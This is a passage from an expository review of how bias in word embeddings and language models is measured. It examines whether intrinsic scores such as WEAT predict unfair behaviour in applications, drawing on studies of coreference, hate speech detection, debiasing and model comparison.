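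The international results compare eight themed word lists and the single word *pretty* with 18 statistics each, giving 162 correlations. The highest R² is 0.33, and 102 are below 0.10. Some of the stronger results make sense. For example, government words lean more female in countries where women have more political power (R² = 0.28), perhaps simply because people there tweet about female ministers.

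Friedman and colleagues also included four lists of random words, which reached an R² of up to 0.09. They describe these lists as uncorrelated with the gender gaps, but the lists seem to correlate with them more often than chance would predict. With 99 countries, an R² above about 0.04 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so chance should produce three or four such results among the 72 comparisons for random words, but 18 have an R² of 0.05 or more. An ordinary p-value would therefore be misleading, and the random lists are a better basis for comparison. Most of the themed results are no stronger than the best results for random words, though the top ones clearly are.

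The method may explain some of the excess. Friedman and colleagues used a fifth of the countries to choose which words on each list to keep, and then calculated R² for all the countries, including that fifth. Countries also differ in ways that affect both the statistics and the tweets. For instance, the sample has 98,000 tweets from Mauritius and ten million from each of the largest countries.

In the study's strongest correlation, women's pay relative to men's was lower in US states where words like *dangerous* and *scary* leaned more female (R² = 0.51). Friedman and colleagues connect this to a theory that men assert dominance when they feel their masculinity is threatened. But their US results include 44 other correlations with themed lists, and one can usually find a theory for whichever is largest. The three lists with the strongest US results, on threat, crime and persistence, are missing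 from the international results, where they could have been tested on new data.

### Conditions for descriptive use

These studies support using projections to describe large collections of text. An analyst can reasonably claim that occupation words as a group became more associated with women over several decades, or that career words lean more male in one collection than in another. The studies do not support estimating the percentage of women in an occupation from its score, or treating one word's movement between two decades as a change in attitudes.

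Even claims about groups of words need checks, because validation in one corpus may not carry over to another. If some statistics or survey ratings exist for the period or place, the analyst can test the scores against those first and then extend the method to words without such data. Garg and colleagues did this for each decade. Repeating the analysis with another algorithm and another corpus also helps, because sources can disagree, as Napp's two did.

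Random word lists of the same length show how large a correlation can be when the words have nothing to do with the question. The analyst should choose the themed lists and the statistics beforehand, report every combination, and hold out some places or periods for a final test. Comparisons also require alternative seed words and a control for their frequency, because name frequency accounted for much of the apparent link between tweets and racial attitudes in the study by van Loon and colleagues.

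## Whether the scores predict harm in applications

A score that matches labour statistics or people's ratings can describe a text well, but engineers often want to use it to judge whether a system built on the vectors will treat people unfairly. Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that vectors reproduce the results of a psychological test. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues say other researchers later began using it to predict bias, through a "somewhat muddy logical journey". They counted 34 papers at language-processing and fairness conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, SEAT. They knew of no earlier study that had tested whether lowering such a score makes an application fairer.

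### From association to harm

The case against reading a score as a measure of harm has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A projection score measures association. It depends only on the vectors and the analyst's word lists.
2. Harm depends on who uses a system, what they use it for and how it affects people.
3. A score is therefore evidence of harm only if someone has shown that the association and the effect go together.

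The first premise follows from the formulas. An association such as *nurse* leaning female illustrates the second, because its effects differ across three uses even though the score of *nurse* is the same in each. A program that sorts news stories into health and sport may work equally well with or without the association. A program that ranks applicants for a nursing job might place men lower because of it. A historian studying the text would want to keep it, since it is the finding.

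Scores can be useful where someone has shown that they predict harm in an application. Otherwise, a lower score doesn't establish that a system is fairer. A developer with no other information could reasonably prefer the lower score as a precaution, as long as the score doesn't replace a test of the system. But Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues worry that the score gives researchers a false sense of security.

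Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) made a broader version of this criticism in *Language (Technology) is Power*, a survey of research on bias in language processing. A third of the papers they surveyed concerned word embeddings, more than twice as many as any other topic. They found that many papers did not explain what they meant by bias or why it was harmful, and they asked researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. A drop in effect size from 1.2 to 0.4 does not provide any of this information.

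A common reply is that some associations are representational harms in themselves. If the names of one ethnic group lie close to words like *filth* and *murder*, the vectors already represent that group in a demeaning way, which is wrong even if nobody loses a job as a result.

Harm includes how groups are portrayed, not only lost jobs and loans. But people don't read word vectors directly, so an association in the vectors becomes a portrayal only when an application shows it to someone, as when a search engine suggests it or a text generator writes it. Popular vectors are used in so many products that it is plausible at least one will display the association, but that prediction about products also needs evidence.

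Most experiments are limited in what they can show. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks measure differences in error rates and so cover only allocational harms. A program that writes text might reproduce stereotypes from its vectors more directly than one that classifies tweets.

### What evidence would validate a score

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies ideas about measurement from the social sciences. Nobody can observe fairness directly, as one can observe length, so researchers infer it from things they can observe and have to justify the inference. A measure should be *reliable*, giving similar results when repeated under similar conditions. It should also be *valid*, which means, among other things, that it agrees with other measures of the same thing, doesn't depend on unrelated things, and predicts the outcomes it should. Jacobs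 and Wallach also ask what happens when people start to use the measure.

Projection scores do poorly on several of these checks. Different seed pairs often assign opposite genders to the same profession, and a name's rarity can raise its unpleasantness score. According to *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) found that the choice of sentence templates and seed words also affects how well such scores agree with the behaviour of language models.

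Prediction can mean at least three things:

- **Comparing models:** do models with higher scores do more harm?
- **Changing a model:** if a developer lowers a model's score, does its harm fall?
- **Finding failures:** does the score of a word or group indicate where a model will go wrong?

A score can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose three systems have scores of 1, 2 and 3 and error gaps of 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. The score correctly predicts which system has the largest error gap. But if the third system's gap came from its own training examples, editing the vectors to lower its score to 1 could leave the gap at 15 points.

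### Making embeddings more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested the second kind of prediction by using two methods to raise and lower the bias of word2vec and fastText embeddings. *Dataset balancing* removes sentences from the training data. It removes some that pair *she* with *housekeeper* to reduce bias, and some that pair *she* with *analyst* to increase it. *Attract-Repel* adjusts trained vectors, pulling chosen pairs of words together and pushing others apart. Both methods change which words are neighbours, unlike the subtraction that Gonen and Goldberg criticised.

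They then trained applications on each version of the vectors, keeping the vectors fixed so that the training could not alter them.

- **Coreference in English.** A coreference system works out which noun a pronoun refers to. The researchers tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". A biased system makes more mistakes when *she* refers to the physician.
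- **Hate speech in English.** The system classifies tweets, and the researchers compared its performance on tweets about men and tweets about women.
- **Hate speech in Spanish.** The comparisons concerned tweets about women and tweets about migrants. The researchers measured the vectors with rebalanced Spanish word lists.

For each application, they calculated the gap between groups in *recall*, the share of real cases the system finds, and in *precision*, the share of its finds that are correct. (They call equal precision "predictive parity", but the formula in their appendix describes equal false-positive rates.) They correlated these gaps with the WEAT effect size for careers and family, mathematics and the arts, or science and the arts. The Spanish experiments used one test for gender and one for migrants.

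Across hundreds of trained systems, no correlation held in every setting. The clearest was in coreference with word2vec, where both gaps had a significant, moderate correlation with WEAT, but there was none with fastText. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that fastText is less predictable because it builds each word's vector partly from shorter strings of letters, so changing one word also affects others that contain the same strings.

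In English hate speech detection, the pooled results showed no relationship. When the two methods were analyzed separately, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the recall gap after Attract-Repel and a moderate negative one after dataset balancing. The same change in WEAT could therefore accompany opposite changes in the recall gap, depending on the method that produced it.

Even the positive correlation is hard to interpret, because the gap started out negative. The study defines the gap as recall for hate speech about men minus recall for hate speech about women, and before any changes it was −6 points. If lowering WEAT lowers the gap further, recall for the two groups becomes less equal.

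The choice of embedding also mattered. Before any changes, precision was 10 points higher for tweets about men with fastText and 4 points lower with word2vec. Neither Spanish test had a positive correlation with the application gaps overall, and the gender test had a moderate negative correlation with the precision gap in fastText. The Spanish results are weaker evidence because there were fewer data points and it was harder to produce a wide range of scores.

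Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing, though they still recommend it for describing human texts. Their data support the conclusion about debiasing for the tests they ran. The data are weaker evidence on whether a better-chosen score would predict harm, because there was never a clear reason why the association between mathematics and men should affect how well a program recognises abuse of women.

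### Matching the word lists to the task

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with word lists that matched each application. WinoBias tests occupations, so they used its stereotypically male and female occupations as target words and *he*, *him*, *she* and *her* as attribute words. For hate speech, they used PMI to find words typical of hateful and harmless tweets, and words typical of each group, then chose among them by hand. They added a comparison between tweets that a program classified as white-sounding and tweets it classified as African American-sounding.

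They produced 45 versions of the vectors for each comparison, again with dataset balancing and Attract-Repel. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and their combined score, F1.

| Application gap | Matched lists | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| WinoBias, fastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
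| Hate speech, tweets about men and women | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, white and African American-sounding tweets | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, the matched lists raised the correlation from near zero to very strong, and they worked for fastText too. Katô and Miyao also tried a second intrinsic score, the Relative Negative Sentiment Bias, which is computed by training a classifier to separate the two attribute sets and comparing its average predictions for the two target sets. With matched lists, its correlations with the WinoBias gaps were 0.56 to 0.67, which Katô and Miyao consider too weak to estimate one from the other.

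The contrast between the columns overstates the effect of choosing better words for the *score*, because the lists used to change the vectors also differed. Katô and Miyao changed the vectors with an expanded version of the matched lists in the matched experiments and with expanded WEAT lists in the others. The vectors for WinoBias occupations may therefore have moved much less with the WEAT lists, leaving less variation for any score to predict. Scoring both collections of vectors with both sets of lists would separate the two explanations.

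A score may also correlate highly over artificially biased vectors but fail to distinguish ordinary ones. Attract-Repel can push *she* and *physician* much further apart than any normal training text would. Two unmodified embeddings are likely to differ less, and random variation in training the coreference system could hide the difference.

Katô and Miyao caution against replacing WinoBias with WEAT even with matched lists. When the WEAT score was zero, the coreference system still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The system learns from its own training examples as well as from the vectors, which may explain why the gap remained.

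For hate speech, matching the lists barely helped. Of 96 correlations across both intrinsic scores and all the lists, only one had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than expected by chance. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference and hate speech detection are different kinds of task. A coreference system links an occupation to a pronoun, which is the same association WEAT measures. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the association of individual words may have little influence on the result.

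They also explain why the F1 gap should hardly change. If words typical of African American English move closer to hateful words, the classifier flags more African American-sounding tweets. It catches more of the real hate speech among them, so recall rises, but it also flags more harmless tweets, so precision falls. F1 combines the two and may stay the same, even though the system censors more innocent people.

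If this reasoning is right, the scores should correlate positively with the precision gap and negatively with the recall gap for race, and the reverse for gender. Katô and Miyao report that their results do not match this prediction well. But with the matched lists, all eight WEAT correlations with precision and recall have the predicted sign, although seven are too small to be significant. There may be a weak effect, but a developer could not rely on it.

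These results show that the title of the 2021 paper, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, is too broad, because a suitable WEAT score can closely follow the gap in coreference. They do not overturn the paper's claim that no correlation holds across all tasks. The new study even failed to reproduce the 2021 paper's one clear positive result, finding correlations close to zero with the standard WEAT lists, word2vec and WinoBias. The two teams trained on different amounts of Wikipedia text (about 440 million words and 3.1 billion), among other differences, and it is unclear which difference mattered.

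Matching also makes the score less convenient. The hate-speech lists came from tweets that people had already labelled for hatefulness and for the group concerned. A developer who has such tweets can measure the gap in the application directly.

### Changing a language model before fine-tuning

A language model is usually trained further, or fine-tuned, before it classifies anything, and it can learn or lose a bias during this stage. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, examined the *bias transfer hypothesis*, the idea that stereotypes a model learns in pre-training lead to harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They found that reducing bias in the pre-trained model may not improve its behaviour after fine-tuning, and that improving the fine-tuning data is more promising.

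However, Steed and colleagues also found that pre-training still matters, because simply changing how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data was ineffective in pre-trained models. A pre-trained model can therefore pass on a bias that neither a correction before fine-tuning nor a simple change to the fine-tuning data removes.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, report a more hopeful result, that bias reduction can carry over to a new task. They fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks with an added objective that reduces bias, then replaced its final classification layer and fine-tuned it on a new task without that objective. They studied hate speech, toxicity, coreference and predicting occupations from short biographies.

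The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Jin and colleagues reduced bias in a model's behaviour on one task, rather than lowering a geometric score, and the benefit carried over to another task.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) first reduced bias in the application and then examined the model's internal vectors. According to Katô and Miyao, Orgad et al. proposed an intrinsic score called *compression*, based on how easily a classifier can extract gender from the vectors, and found that it correlates fairly well with bias in applications. The study covered only gender, but it suggests that some of the earlier failures came from WEAT and not from intrinsic measurement in general.

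Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested whether correcting a model's bias before using it makes its decisions about people fairer. They used small versions of the language models Llama, Gemma and Phi. Their intrinsic measure compares the probabilities of the answers *women* and *men* to questions like "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", rather than using a projection. They then trained the models to make the two answers about equally likely, with a penalty to preserve the models' other abilities. The average difference between the probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama, from 0.61 to 0.09 in Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.03 in Phi.

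Next, they used the models to predict employment, high income or credit risk from descriptions of people. They measured the gaps between women and men in accuracy, in the share who receive a positive prediction, and in error rates. When they fine-tuned the models for these tasks, 23 of 27 gaps were smaller in the corrected models than in the original ones. When they instead kept the language models fixed and trained a simple classifier on their vectors, 24 of 27 were smaller.

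This is good evidence that a correction before fine-tuning can help, but the benefit was small. Averaged over the nine combinations of fine-tuned model and dataset, the gap in positive predictions fell by about 5 per cent, from 0.159 to 0.151, and the gap in error rates fell by about 8 per cent, from 0.270 to 0.248. By comparison, the intrinsic measure had fallen by 85 to 93 per cent.

Some harm also doesn't show in the average. When the fine-tuned Llama model assessed credit risk, the gap in positive predictions rose from 0.050 to 0.118 and the gap in error rates from 0.130 to 0.240. The credit dataset is small, so chance may have contributed. Still, a developer who checked only the intrinsic measure would have seen an improvement of almost 90 per cent while the application became less fair.

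Arzaghi and colleagues attribute the improvements to the reduced gender associations. A useful control would be to give another copy of each model the same amount of training on neutral questions and then test it on the same tasks. Their training questions and much of the later testing both concerned money, so the result may depend on this match, as it did for coreference.

### Comparing models with one another

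A buyer choosing between models needs to know whether the one with the lower score will do less harm. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared scores with application behaviour across 19 language models and found that the two do not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatched metrics and noisy test data. Katô and Miyao describe one of these corrections, in which the researchers calculated the intrinsic score using toxic and non-toxic words chosen from the application's own dataset.

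With only nineteen models, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95 per cent interval from about −0.45 to 0.45, so the data can't exclude a moderate relationship. Katô and Miyao add that none of the models had been debiased, which may have limited the range of scores.

Model quality can distort such comparisons. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) examined 131 versions of CLIP, a type of model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. The study compared each model's effect sizes on 26 association tests with its performance on 35 image tasks. "Downstream performance" here means how well a model does those tasks, not how fairly it treats people.

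More capable models had larger effect sizes for flowers and insects (correlations from 0.44 to 0.69) and for instruments and weapons (0.71 to 0.82). They also had larger effect sizes for associating European Americans with pleasantness more than African Americans (0.35) when both the groups and the pleasant or unpleasant concepts were images. More capable models presumably represent many associations more clearly, including prejudiced ones. A model may therefore score low because it has learned little overall. Comparing the race score with the flower score in the same model would help to detect this.

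The gender tests showed the opposite pattern. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected women to be closer to pleasant words than men are. In two of the four combinations of images and text, this association was weaker in more capable models (correlations of −0.27 and −0.51). The correlation between performance and "bias" therefore depends on which associations one counts.

### Finding particular failures

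A score that cannot rank models could still be useful to an auditor if it indicates which words, images or groups to check. The strongest correlations in this literature come from studies of this use.

Sivakumar and colleagues studied Llama, Falcon and Mistral models adapted by prompting, without further training. For each WinoBias occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the sentence contained a male pronoun rather than a female one. They measured this first from the probabilities the model assigned to possible continuations, which they treat as intrinsic bias, and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The two measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94 across 40 occupations in every model. In a question-answering test, the lowest correlation for any model was 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but only 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for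 nationality.

This shows that a model's occupational biases keep much the same pattern when the user changes the prompt. It is not evidence for projection scores, because Sivakumar and colleagues used no vectors. They applied the same measure to the same kind of sentence both times, which removes the mismatch in earlier studies but also makes a high correlation more likely. They do not claim that one bias causes the other.

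A high correlation can also coexist with a large drop in harm. In sentences with only one grammatical reading, the smaller Llama model was initially 27.7 points more accurate when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. With a multiple-choice prompt, the difference was 6.9 points. The correlation between the two sets of occupation scores was nevertheless 0.98, because a correlation ignores the overall size of the scores. (The paper gives identical multiple-choice results for this model and Mistral, so one set is probably a copying error.)

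Prompts can change the pattern too. When Sivakumar and colleagues told the smaller Llama model that most people in each occupation had the gender opposite to the stereotype, its average occupational bias fell from 27.8 to 9.3 per cent and the correlation became −0.47. The same approach did not work consistently in other models.

Prompt-based measures of association may be more promising than measures of vectors. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, point out that the studies behind the scepticism about intrinsic scores examined models' internal vectors. They cite work by Bai and colleagues in which a model chooses whether to pair words like *home* and *career* with *Julia* or *Ben*, and report that such tests predict real-world bias better than vector-based scores do. Because these tests measure a model's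 behaviour, they blur the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic measurement.

Bias scores correlate strongly with an application's output when the application uses the vectors directly. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, studied systems that retrieve text for an image, or images for a text, without further training. In one experiment, they gave each photograph of a face a WEAT-like score based on its similarity to 25 very positive and 25 very negative words. The system then retrieved the 500 best-matching words from about 20,000, and the researchers averaged people's ratings of how pleasant those words are. Over 114 analyses of this kind, the correlation between the scores and the retrieved material averaged 0.83.

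In CLIP, the retrieval step ranks words by the same cosines used to compute the score, so a strong correlation is almost inevitable. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the correlations vary between social groups and are weaker for underrepresented ones. That variation is informative, but the average correlation is not very surprising. They found a similar correlation, 0.86, in a baseline that tested only whether pleasantness carries over to the retrieved material.

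The correlations also compare images only within one group, such as one photograph of a Black woman with another. They can't show whether photographs of Black women, as a group, retrieve more negative words than photographs of white men, which is the difference that matters most for fairness. Many of the images were also blends of other faces, so they are not independent cases.

Despite these limits, the study identifies a case in which association affects behaviour almost directly. If a search engine ranks pages by the cosine between a query and a page, as in the hypothetical example of John and Mary's web pages, a gendered difference in cosine is a difference in ranking score. An auditor still has to show that the difference is large enough to change the order and that the order affects people. Fine-tuning weakens the connection between association and behaviour. Ghate, Charlesworth and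 colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabello and colleagues that found no consistent correlation between the two in fine-tuned models of images and text.

Jeliński and colleagues propose their measure of change, ΔB, as a quick way to flag fine-tuned models that may have become more biased. Checking a model takes about three minutes, compared with 9 to 156 minutes for the behavioural tests they used. To test ΔB on models that were not blends of two others, they trained 21 versions of Llama with different proportions of harmful data. ΔB perfectly separated the versions with increased bias from the rest when bias was measured by agreement with stereotypes. When bias was measured by toxic text, ΔB scored only 0.65, where chance is 0.5.

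The perfect result was easier to achieve than it sounds, because both ΔB and agreement with stereotypes jumped between versions trained on no harmful data and versions trained on 10 per cent, then changed little. The alarm therefore mainly detected whether a version had been trained on any harmful data. Jeliński and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to tests of behaviour. They also warn that training a model to keep ΔB small may not make what it writes any less biased.
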